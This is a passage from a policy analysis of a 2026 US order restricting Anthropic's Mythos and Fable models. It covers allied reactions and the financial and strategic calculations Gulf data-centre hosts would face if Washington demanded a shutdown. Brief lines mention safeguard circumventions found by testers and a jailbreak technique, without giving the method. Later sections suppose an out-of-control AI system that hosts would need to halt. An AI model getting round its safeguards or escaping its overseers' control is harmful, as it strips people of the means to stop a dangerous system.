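Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to restore British access. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. Administration officials indicated that if they relaxed the order, they would more likely do so worldwide, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

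British ministers were careful in public. On 16 June one told the House of Lords that the government was in touch with Washington and that it was not for her to discuss American export decisions (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). She also pointed to £1.6 billion of spending on sovereign AI. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that Britain's own AI capability was now the central question for national security. Al Carns, a member of parliament, was less restrained and complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026).

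Britain could probably judge Washington's claim better than any other European government, because its AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. One peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. If so, Britain had evidence that gave some support to Washington's concern. The minister confirmed the testing but did not respond to the peer's claim. The government asked for access and waited, neither endorsing the order nor publicly disputing it.

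### Brussels negotiates

The Commission was conciliatory too. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said on 15 June that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). Two days later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told G7 leaders and technology executives in Evian, France, that the United States and the EU needed to be strong partners in AI, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

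Members of the European Parliament were angrier. Renew Europe, the liberal group, condemned Trump's decision in *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026) and called for faster investment in European computing. Aura Salla, a Finnish member, said Europe couldn't keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. The Commission had already published a plan for this, its Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before the order.

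Virkkunen then visited Washington in the week of 22 June and raised the ban with the administration herself, and the Commission was also talking to Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*. It's not clear what the talks achieved. The next day Washington relaxed the order, but only for American organisations.

### Paris, and a quieter Berlin

France reacted most strongly. On 16 June the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would get a tool built on models from the French AI company Mistral. He said France's domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French firm to replace the American software company Palantir, though Palantir replied that its contract remained in force. He also said France could not "rely on the goodwill of certain partners", Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off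 AI alarms for US allies*. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, and the conservative Bruno Retailleau broadly agreed. Mélenchon said his party refused to let France become a digital colony of the United States, and Retailleau called the episode a wake-up call.

President Emmanuel Macron was meanwhile trying to regain access to the models. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that, as host of the G7 summit, he led talks on making the most advanced models available through "trusted partners" and discussed options with Amodei. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes one version, raised with Lutnick, in which allied countries or companies could qualify for the best American models.

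France was therefore seeking access to American models and independence from them in the same week. The two aims were compatible, because Mistral's models lag behind and France would need the American ones during the years it would take to build a replacement. But a trusted-partner scheme would give Washington an established way to decide who stays trusted, so France would still have some of the dependence that Lecornu was complaining about.

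The German government doesn't appear to have made a public statement. The German politicians who spoke up were members of the European Parliament and weren't speaking for the government. Alexandra Geese said the order showed that Washington saw Europe as an enemy, while Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK.

### Silence in the Gulf

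No public reaction from the Emirati, Saudi or Qatari government is known. Newspapers in Doha and Abu Dhabi covered the order sceptically, but their articles are not evidence of either government's view. In Doha, Rehmat (2026) wrote in *The moral of the Fable* that the national security story was full of holes and asked what the ban was really for. In *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, Combs (2026) reported for Abu Dhabi's The National that the restrictions had surprised analysts and technology experts.

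The Gulf governments had reasons to keep quiet. The UAE was promoted to Country Group A:5 less than a month after the order, an odd time for Abu Dhabi to criticise American export controls. Saudi Arabia and Qatar also needed licences for the chips they hoped to buy. The Gulf's best-known AI projects were for OpenAI and xAI, so losing two Anthropic models probably cost its data centres little business. The governments may also have complained in private. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of how they would answer a request to act against a large tenant.

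### How Washington lifted the order

Washington first eased the order on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable stayed offline, and allies still had neither model.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls completely, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In return Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked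 more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, and computing power for joint research.

The settlement that ended the order was between Washington and Anthropic. It covered safeguards and American access to future models, and included no promises to allies. Allied lobbying may have helped to end the order, as may Amodei's meeting with Trump at the G7, after which Trump said he no longer considered the company a national security threat.

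Foreign access to Mythos took longer. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend it to international partners. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, without access to the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Part of that delay came from the EU's own need for secure arrangements, not from the order.

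By then, OpenAI had limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners without being ordered to, reportedly at the US government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't cooperate. Host governments may therefore see more restrictions that developers accept quietly, with no order to support or oppose.

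### What a host would face if it had to act

No European government is known to have obstructed the June order, and since Washington wanted nothing more from them, even France can be said to have joined. But standing aside was easy, because governments could have done little to obstruct the order. A French court could have told a data centre to keep serving Fable, but this would have required cooperation from Anthropic, which controlled the service.

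The governments also wanted more access to the models than Washington would allow, and agreeing to halt a local site would mean accepting less. Their dependence on American AI could therefore make them reluctant to act. It could also make them afraid to refuse, since Washington could withhold other models. In June, this dependence led them to petition and to plan alternatives. Leicht told Axios, in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, that no other country was close enough in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider.

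An out-of-control AI system would give host governments their own reason to act, which Starmer and Macron lacked in June. In an emergency, they might act within hours on evidence they would otherwise spend weeks examining. They would still need some evidence, and in June Washington gave even the developer little more than a verbal account of a jailbreak. Britain could ask its own institute to examine the system, but a host without such testers would have to rely on Washington's account or find someone else to check it.

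Host governments would also have more leverage if Washington needed their help. Washington could tell London there was zero chance of an exemption because the order worked without British help. But a government asked to send inspectors into a locally run data centre could ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access to the developer's other models or a share in testing the suspect one. Washington would find it harder to refuse while the machines were still running.

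## What would a Gulf government lose, as host and as investor?

A Gulf government that halted a developer's computing could lose money as both host and investor. As host, it would have an expensive data centre standing idle. As investor, it might see its shares in the developer fall, because Gulf state funds have bought into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Washington's order would push the shares down whatever the host did, so refusing would mainly save the cost of the idle site, even though the shares are worth far more than a few weeks of idle time.

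### What the three governments want

Gulf governments still depend largely on oil and gas, but they expect the income and influence from crude to shrink. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, describes AI as their hedge, an industry they are funding with today's oil revenue and hope can replace some of that revenue. All six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the regional bloc, have published national AI strategies. Their leaders also hope AI will improve their armies and intelligence services and give them more bargaining power with countries that need computing as well as oil.

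Gulf governments also want their own models. The UAE released Falcon Arabic and a stronger version, Falcon-H1, in 2025, and Saudi Arabia's Humain has an Arabic model called ALLaM. These models would keep working if Washington stopped an American developer, provided they had machines to run on.

The hope that G42 or Humain would train models to rival American ones has faded somewhat. Just Security reports that most new Gulf deals apply existing technology, and that Saudi officials were already emphasising applications over training before the war with Iran. This makes a halt more disruptive, because an application built on an American model stops working when the model does.

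### How much rests on one tenant

The UAE has gone furthest as a host. OpenAI's Stargate UAE accounts for 1 of the 5 gigawatts planned at the Abu Dhabi campus, but the first two buildings belong to that project. Halting it in 2027 could leave the whole campus idle if no other buildings are running by then.

Humain is younger. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. PIF now owns 51%, and Aramco, the state oil company, has bought the other 49% and is putting in about $2.6 billion in cash this year. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) gives Humain's target as 3 gigawatts by 2030. *The Landlord Question* (Marks) gives 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6 by 2034, so Humain has either raised its target or changed what it counts.

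In October, Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, in phases starting late this year (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). That is only about 3% of the 3-gigawatt target. The 500-megawatt site planned for xAI would be six times as large, so losing xAI as a tenant would hurt Humain badly.

Qatar's plan is the newest and the least tied to one developer. Its national AI company, QAI, has announced a $20 billion partnership with the investment firm Brookfield, and Qatar has a separate national fund of $2.5 billion, according to *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN* (Blake, 2026). No leading developer is known to have taken a large share of Qatar's computing, so the government currently has little business with one that it could halt.

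Marks calls Saudi Arabia a would-be AI landlord, one that supplies the building and power while tenants bring chips, models and customers. Marks thinks a computing tenant is less likely to leave than an oil customer, because its data, model weights and users are tied to the site and expensive to move. So a tenant would probably tolerate a halt of a few weeks.

Replacing a tenant that Washington had shut down for good would be harder. Marks doubts that there are enough Western customers to fill the data centers the Gulf is building, since American developers have committed most of their training through 2027 to suppliers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A host could still look for another American developer to fill an empty hall, but it could replace American chips only by turning to China.

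### The cost of an idle site

Epoch AI projects that the full Stargate UAE cluster will cost $37.9 billion. If its owners write off that sum evenly over five years, each idle day wastes about $21 million of the investment, and a 30-day halt wastes about $620 million. The full cluster won't exist before 2028 on this projection, so a halt next year would affect only the first 200 megawatts, whose cost Epoch AI puts at $7.6 billion.

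| Stargate UAE | Capital cost | One idle day | 30-day halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings (200 MW) | $7.6 billion | $4.2 million | $125 million |
| Full cluster (1,000 MW) | $37.9 billion | $21 million | $620 million |

The sum is approximate because it assumes that every chip stands idle and that the equipment loses value at a steady rate. Buildings and power lines last for decades, so writing them off over five years overstates their share of the cost. Chips lose value fastest when they are new, so an idle day costs more in the first year than in the fifth.

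The owners have also already spent the money, so in a halt they would lose rent. To break even, a site has to earn at least its running costs plus its write-off, so the lost rent for the full cluster would be at least roughly $21 million a day if the business is sound. The owners would save some electricity, but at the Saudi cloud-computing tariff that Marks cites, 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt load costs only about $1.2 million a day.

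A different method gives a similar figure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated $550 million for a year's delay at 100 megawatts, which scales to about $460 million for a month's delay at 1,000 megawatts.

The Emirati side might not bear the whole loss. If the lease obliges OpenAI to pay for capacity it can't use, OpenAI bears the loss for as long as it can pay. If Oracle owns some of the chips, it shares the loss. The loss would also be smaller if Washington wanted only one developer's models shut off and had no objection to the site itself, because G42 could then rent the same chips to another customer once it had found one and prepared the machines.

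Either way, $620 million is 1.6% of the cluster's expected cost. Washington could make up for that loss fairly easily. For example, G42's place on the list of approved chip buyers lapses in April 2027, and an extension would be worth more to the company than a month's rent.

### Lost customers and a damaged name

The sum leaves out customers who move elsewhere during a halt and don't come back. It also leaves out damage to a country's reputation as a safe place to build, which could cost much more. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) puts the region's pipeline of data-centre projects at $153 billion. If a halt drove away 1% of that, the Gulf would lose projects worth about $1.5 billion, though only the profit on them would be a true loss.

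Enforcing a US order would probably not drive American tenants away from a Gulf host. They are already subject to US government orders at home, so a host that enforces one adds little to their risk. A host that refused would worry them more, because it might not receive more chips. American tenants also need data centre space abroad. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and describes the Gulf states as competing to host the computing that developers can't place at home.

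Other customers might react worse. Soliman says the UAE aims to export computing and is expanding across Europe, Africa and Asia. A government in one of those regions may prefer Abu Dhabi to Virginia partly because it is outside the United States, and would reconsider if a whole Emirati site shut down at Washington's request. The UAE would therefore have good reason to ask for an order that named one developer and let other customers' work continue.

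Tenants would also care what the host did with the model. Marks points out that nobody has settled whose law governs the weights when an American company trains a model in a Saudi data centre, or whether the Saudi government could block a US government demand to disclose the model. A host that cut the power and left the disks alone would frighten future tenants much less than one that kept a copy of the model.

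### What the Gulf funds own

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November 2026. A one per cent stake was then worth $17.5 billion, about 28 times the cost of idling the full Stargate UAE cluster for a month.

Abu Dhabi's main AI investor is MGX, which launched in 2024 with G42 and Mubadala, an older state fund, as founding partners. MGX holds shares in all three developers. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX's Anthropic stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the 19 November close. Anthropic was worth just under $1.8 trillion that day on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares it may still have to issue, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). The gain alone equals about 1.1% of that value, so MGX must own somewhat more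 than 1.1% of the company.

MGX's stake in OpenAI is harder to estimate. MGX co-led the $122 billion round that OpenAI completed around the end of March. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) names it as one of five firms leading a portion of about $10 billion. At the round's valuation of $852 billion, that portion came to less than 1.2% of the company, and MGX bought only part of it, adding to the stake it already held. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI was discussing another $30 billion with MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock.

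Saudi Arabia's known exposure is to xAI, which merged into Elon Musk's SpaceX this year. The Saudi wealth fund, PIF, held about 154 million SpaceX shares on 30 September, or about 1.1% of the company, worth $23.25 billion. *Saudi Arabia's Wealth Fund Has 80% of Its U.S. Stock Portfolio* (Ehsan, 2026) put their value at about $21.84 billion by 17 November. The Saudi AI company Humain had separately invested $3 billion in xAI. That stake was converted into SpaceX shares, which *PIF orders into the SpaceX IPO?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) valued at up to $4 billion in June. It isn't clear whether PIF's total includes Humain's shares. An order against xAI would threaten only part of the value of these holdings, because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet.

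The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), the state's sovereign wealth fund, has joined three Anthropic funding rounds since September 2025. The latest, this spring, raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Qatar has also invested in xAI, according to *SpaceX surge further boosts Saudi billionaire prince’s fortune* (Nair, 2026). The size of its stakes isn't public.

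These are large sums even for rich states, but PIF and QIA could absorb them. PIF has about $900 billion in assets, of which its SpaceX shares make up around 2.4%. QIA has more than $580 billion. MGX is more exposed, since its Anthropic gain alone equals a fifth of the $100 billion it hopes to manage, a target reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Outside investors would bear some of any MGX loss, because MGX raised a fund of nearly $50 billion from them and has been putting it into OpenAI, xAI, chips and data centres (Dina, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, 2026).

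### Would a stake make a host refuse?

A US order against a listed AI developer would lower its share price in New York before the government in Abu Dhabi had decided whether to join the action. Owning a stake in the developer therefore gives the host government a reason to refuse only if refusing would prevent some of that fall.

A host with a small part of a developer's computing can't prevent much of the fall in share price that a US order would cause. Suppose that Anthropic rented computing in the UAE, that MGX's stake were worth $20 billion, and that an order from Washington halved the share price. MGX would lose $10 billion. If the Emirati government refused to join the action and kept Anthropic's machines running, the shares might fall by 48% instead, and MGX would lose $9.6 billion. On these invented percentages, refusing would save MGX $400 million, and the government would put the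 chips for a 5-gigawatt campus at risk. Refusing could also increase the loss if Washington responded by treating the developer more harshly.

Washington could also freeze the shares, because they are in American companies. Sanctions on a fund that owned them would freeze its whole US portfolio, including its stakes in companies that had nothing to do with the dispute.

MGX and QIA both owned shares in Anthropic at the time of the June order against the company, yet neither fund's government is known to have objected in public. MGX bought more shares in the November offering. The order lasted less than three weeks and never threatened Anthropic's survival, so this is weak evidence of how either government would respond to a harsher one.

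Refusal would make financial sense if it could save the company, but the developer would need to have much of its computing in the host country and enough money and chips to continue without the United States. No leading developer is close to that. These companies don't depend mainly on Gulf money, either. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank committed $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The announcement of Anthropic's $65 billion round by GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign fund, lists MGX among the significant investors but not among the six that led it. The Gulf funds together could pay for a rescue, but they couldn't supply the chips.

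A large shareholder has a much better reason to lobby, either against an order it hears is coming or to have one lifted. The Gulf states are well placed to do this. According to Just Security, before Washington approved G42's chips in November 2025, Sheikh Tahnoun, the UAE's national security adviser, spent half a billion dollars on a share of a cryptocurrency company. The Trump family had founded the company with the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. A man with such a connection can probably get a hearing, though this doesn't prove that the purchase won the approval.

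Washington, though, has a reason not to warn a host that owns shares. A fund with $20 billion in a developer could sell its stake before the announcement, or start selling and alert other traders. American officials might therefore tell Abu Dhabi later than London, leaving the Emiratis less time to examine the evidence before Washington wanted an answer. Some of their apparent reluctance to act might just be a delay while they examined it.

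### Holders of a rival's shares

Stopping one developer would send its customers to the others. MGX owns part of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it would recover some of its loss on one through the other two. Saudi Arabia might gain from an order against OpenAI or Anthropic, which could bring business to xAI and raise the value of PIF's SpaceX shares. An order against xAI would hurt PIF as a shareholder and Humain as a shareholder and landlord. On money alone, Riyadh should help quickly with an order against OpenAI or Anthropic and lobby hard against one targeting xAI.

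This applies best when Washington has quarrelled with one company or suspects it of a leak. If Washington announced that an AI system was out of control, investors might sell their shares in every AI company, because they would expect governments to restrict the others too. Owning stakes in several developers would then be no protection. The shareholders' best hope would be a quick end to the crisis, which a host could help bring about by switching off the machines.

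### What the war has done to returns

The war has made Gulf data centres a worse investment. The Just Security article assumes a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in building costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital cost a year, or about $190 million a year for the full Stargate UAE cluster. On those assumptions, which it calls relatively conservative, returns in the UAE are likely to fall below those in the US.

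The estimated returns are for new data centres, but the owners of a finished one have already paid for it and owe its insurance premium whether or not the machines run. If the war delays competing sites nearby, the finished one may even earn a higher rent. So the war doesn't much reduce what a host would lose by halting the computing it already has.

Weaker returns probably reduce Washington's hold on a host government a little, at least where the host is thinking only about money. They lower the value of the sites the host hopes to build next, and most of Washington's leverage lies in that future business. A government that no longer expects to make money on its next gigawatt has less to fear from losing the chips for it, and less to gain by pleasing the people who license them. The host also has less future business to damage by complying, which makes compliance easier, but this effect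 is probably smaller.

Gulf governments have so far stayed interested in AI. EnterpriseAM noted in June that their funds kept buying into it while Iran was striking the region. But more of the money is going abroad. MGX and its partners have completed their purchase of Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expanding it, Varghese reports. MGX also plans a campus of up to 3 gigawatts in France with Mistral, which would get priority access, and the state investment bank Bpifrance.

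As Abu Dhabi moves money from its own buildings into American companies, it has less to lose as host but more assets that Washington could freeze. The French campus is an exception to this shift, and Just Security sees it as a sign that Abu Dhabi wants to keep some options outside both the American and the Chinese AI industries.

### Who decides

In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoun has a hand in the data centre, the state's investments and relations with Washington, which separate ministries would handle in most countries. He controls G42, advises the president on national security and chairs MGX's board, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Doubles Down on AI* (2026). The president would make the final decision, but he would probably hear the case from Tahnoun first.

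The decision is even more concentrated in Saudi Arabia. Mohammed bin Salman is crown prince, prime minister and chairman of PIF (PIF website), which controls Humain. PIF's strategy for 2026 to 2030 (PIF, 2026) requires the fund both to earn long-term returns and to transform the Saudi economy, so the crown prince already has to weigh SpaceX shares against data centres at home. Qatar is also a monarchy, and its state fund backs QAI, so the emir would presumably make the final decision there.

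Such governments can move fast. Tahnoun could agree to a request or refuse it in an afternoon, while a European cabinet might send it to its lawyers for a month. He wouldn't need a vote in parliament or the consent of a private landlord. With so few people involved, there may also be nobody whose job is to say that the system is dangerous when its owner would rather keep it running. If Tahnoun asked for more evidence, Washington would find it hard to tell whether he was asking as national security adviser or as chairman of MGX.

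## Would Gulf ties to Washington and Beijing speed compliance or slow it?

Gulf ties to Washington and Beijing would probably speed compliance with a US demand about a data centre. Gulf governments depend on the United States for protection, weapons and chips, and on China for much of their trade. The demand could affect both relationships, but China has little reason to defend an American developer. A host could still use its other options to seek concessions, and Saudi Arabia is freer to do so than the UAE or Qatar.

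### What hedging predicts

In international relations, hedging means keeping useful ties with rival powers so as not to depend wholly on either. The Malaysian political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik gave an influential definition in *The Essence of Hedging* (2008), a study of how Malaysia and Singapore handled China's rise. A hedging state takes measures that deliberately work against each other, because the stakes are high and it can't tell which power will prevail or keep its promises. It might trade heavily with one power and train its troops with the other, so that it has something to fall back on if either relationship goes bad.

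Other scholars have applied the idea to the Gulf. Yoel Guzansky argued in 2015 that the small monarchies relied on the United States for protection while maintaining relations with Iran. Jean-Loup Samaan's *Strategic Hedging in the Arabian Peninsula* (2018) treats their growing ties with Asian powers as insurance against an American withdrawal. Emirati officials describe their own policy similarly. One of them, Omran Sharaf, said in 2024 that the countries best at navigating between the great powers benefit most, according to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS.

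Hedging between Washington and Beijing depends on staying vague, and an urgent demand makes that difficult. If Washington demands that a cluster be shut down by midnight, the host has to say yes or no. A hedging host would try to blur its answer. It might comply but say nothing in public, ask for terms first, or do Beijing a favour elsewhere to make up for it. It would also delay if the consequences were small.

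But Kuik thought that states can't hedge when an immediate threat drives them to an ally for protection, or when great-power rivalry gets so bad that everyone has to choose a side. A Gulf host's answer would therefore depend a good deal on how badly it needs American protection and whether it has already chosen a side on AI.

### American protection

Gulf states need American protection more than they did before the war with Iran. Qatar hosts Al Udeid, the largest American air base in the Middle East, and American aircraft also fly from the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In October 2025, after an Israeli air strike on Doha, Trump signed an order promising to treat any armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States. The next month, the United States signed a defence agreement with Saudi Arabia and made it a major non-NATO ally.

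Iran then attacked the industry that was supposed to tie the Gulf to Washington. Data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were among the first targets of its drones and missiles in March 2026, and the Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening Stargate UAE. Just Security reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. By then, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March.

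Gulf governments rely heavily on American Patriot and THAAD interceptors for missile defence. Even if Washington never mentions this, an official in Abu Dhabi who wants the next delivery on time will hesitate to refuse a request the White House calls urgent. An open threat to withhold air defence would be less believable, because doing so would also expose American troops and American-owned data centres. Washington also needs its Gulf bases, so a host could ask for something in return for complying without much fear of being abandoned.

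The strikes have probably also made an outage less frightening. Amazon's customers in the UAE and Bahrain had to find other computing capacity or do without it for months. Halting one developer for a few weeks would disrupt less than that, though a much larger cluster would be harder to replace.

### What the UAE and Qatar have signed

The UAE and Qatar have moved some way towards siding with Washington on AI. Both joined Pax Silica in January 2026, a month after Washington launched it to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and computing for AI. Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement* (2026) calls the programme a crucial part of an American effort to stop allies from working with China. Countries take part on the strength of what their industries can offer, without formal defence commitments, according to The New Arab's *What is Pax Silica and why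 Qatar, UAE joined the US-led alliance* (2026).

Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026, but Saudi Arabia did not. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom.

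The San Francisco Declaration covers sensitive technologies, meaning goods, software, know-how and factories whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage. It also covers critical infrastructure such as ports, power networks, communications and digital platforms. The signatories promise to work together to protect both, and call for stronger enforcement of their national rules against undue access, influence or control. They propose five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of AI, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

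None of these commitments would oblige Abu Dhabi or Doha to switch off a data centre. Bureaucracy Times points out that the declaration leaves open how governments will carry it out. A host looking for an excuse not to comply could even cite the declaration, because it counts disruption of digital infrastructure among the harms that members should prevent.

Washington could stretch the language in the other direction. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces a version of the founding Pax Silica text that refers to coordinating enforcement against control by "countries or entities of concern". American officials could call a blacklisted developer such an entity. But the Government of Lithuania's published copy omits those words and refers to cooperation instead of coordination, so not every partner seems to have accepted the stronger version.

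The State Department has already loosely linked Pax Silica to action against a developer. In June, while the order against Anthropic was in force, The National (2026) asked a department representative about it, who answered that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible, and that the coalition was "built exactly on that understanding". A request to halt a site in Abu Dhabi might well include a similar statement.

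The UAE has offered more than the text asks for. In February G42 proposed a system that would continuously verify where its American chips are, who controls them and whether anyone is using them without authorization, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). If G42 builds the system as described, Washington could check a claim that a model had stopped without waiting for one of the periodic audits used now. An honest host would benefit as much as Washington, because it could quickly prove that it had complied.

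Over the summer Washington also pressed its partners to choose between it and Beijing on AI. China launched a rival body in July, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding countries, according to IAPP. A month later it had 38 members, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August the State Department drafted a letter to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI, warning that they couldn't belong to both camps. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft said, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Washington later sent the letter, according to Dragoman (2026), a consultancy's digest.

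Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both, so the UAE and Qatar had evidently not joined the Chinese body. Three months later, the two Gulf states signed in San Francisco.

Signing required little of them, though. The declaration doesn't name China. Pax Silica has few tangible results so far, and critics call it unfocused and non-binding, as Bean acknowledges in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* while defending the initiative. The signatures are decent evidence of which way the two governments lean on AI, but it's hard to infer from them how fast either government would act on a request.

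### Business with China

Outside AI, the Emiratis do not intend to choose between Washington and Beijing. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, with non-oil trade of $82 billion in 2023, up 34% in two years. In July 2024 the Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang. A senior official told CSIS that a complete break with China was "anathema" to policymakers. Another accepted a break in sensitive technology, which he described as an isolated part of the economy.

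Gulf technology companies still have ties to China, even where they work closely with the United States. G42 removed its Chinese equipment under American pressure, but its Chinese shareholdings reportedly went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees. The state-owned telecoms company e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei in February 2024 and a $1 billion cloud deal with Amazon eight months later. Alibaba has run a cloud region in Dubai since 2016 and serves Saudi Arabia through a joint venture in Riyadh.

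Huawei has a cloud region in Riyadh. Saudi buyers could turn to it when American clouds involved extra reviews, according to War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025). No large group of customers is known to have switched. But having an alternative helped buyers negotiate better prices and terms with American companies, and a government could use it the same way in talks with Washington.

Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, expects most countries to keep managing their dependence at each level of the technology, from minerals to law, without joining a camp. The UAE, which uses American chips and Chinese telecoms equipment, fits that description.

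Trade with China gives a host a reason to delay only if complying with Washington would put that trade at risk, and the best evidence suggests it wouldn't. When G42 removed its Chinese hardware, which a company representative valued at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, Beijing did not complain publicly, although it had retaliated against other countries for similar steps. CSIS suspected a quiet understanding between Beijing and Abu Dhabi. If Beijing tolerated the removal of Huawei equipment, it is unlikely to punish Abu Dhabi for switching off machines used by OpenAI.

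Ties with China could also make delay riskier. If a Gulf government asked for two weeks to study the evidence, American officials would worry about what happened to the model weights in the meantime. They would worry more if Chinese engineers worked for a nearby telecoms company.

### Anger over the war, and a search for other suppliers

Resentment of Washington is probably a stronger reason for Gulf states to hold back. Just Security describes the conflict as an American "war of choice" that has harmed Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, and reports growing frustration among Emirati leaders by early summer. Gulf officials had hoped that hosting American AI would secure American protection even after oil lost its importance, but the data centres became targets.

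Saudi Arabia has been looking beyond the United States for security. It proposed that Iran and its neighbours promise not to attack one another, under an agreement that would take the Helsinki Accords of 1975 as its model and not depend on Washington, according to The Deep Dive's *Saudi Arabia Is Building a Post-War Middle East Security Pact* (2026). In early August it signed a mutual defence pact with Turkey and Pakistan. Dragoman reads the defence pact as a hedge against American unpredictability but doubts it would have much practical effect. Pakistan has previously refused Saudi requests for help in Yemen and values its role as a mediator with Iran.

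A government that thinks Washington misjudged Iran, and that was harmed by the mistake, may be slower to accept its claims about an AI system. It could ask for proof without being disloyal. Its doubts would matter most when the evidence was thin or the dispute looked political.

Gulf companies are also buying technology from outside both blocs. Besides MGX's campus with Mistral in France, Saudi Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French maker of quantum computers. Humain and the Canadian developer Cohere agreed in July to build a large AI site and develop models together, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain, Canada’s Cohere join forces on AI infrastructure* (2026). TradeArabia's *Humain, DataVolt join forces with Nebius for giga AI campus in NEOM* (2026) reports that Humain and DataVolt signed a preliminary agreement in October with Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company, for a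 very large campus at NEOM.

These deals diversify the Gulf's tenants and models but do little to diversify its chips. Mistral, Cohere and Nebius all rely on Nvidia, and Pasqal's quantum machines can't train or run a large language model. A host that defied Washington would therefore risk its Canadian and European projects as well as its American ones. If it complied, it could offer the empty space to other tenants. The diversification thus makes it easier to join US-led action, though the companies presumably didn't make the deals for that reason.

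### Could Chinese chips replace American ones?

A host that refused Washington would eventually lose its supply of American chips. In 2026, it could not credibly threaten to turn to China instead for a leading developer's computing.

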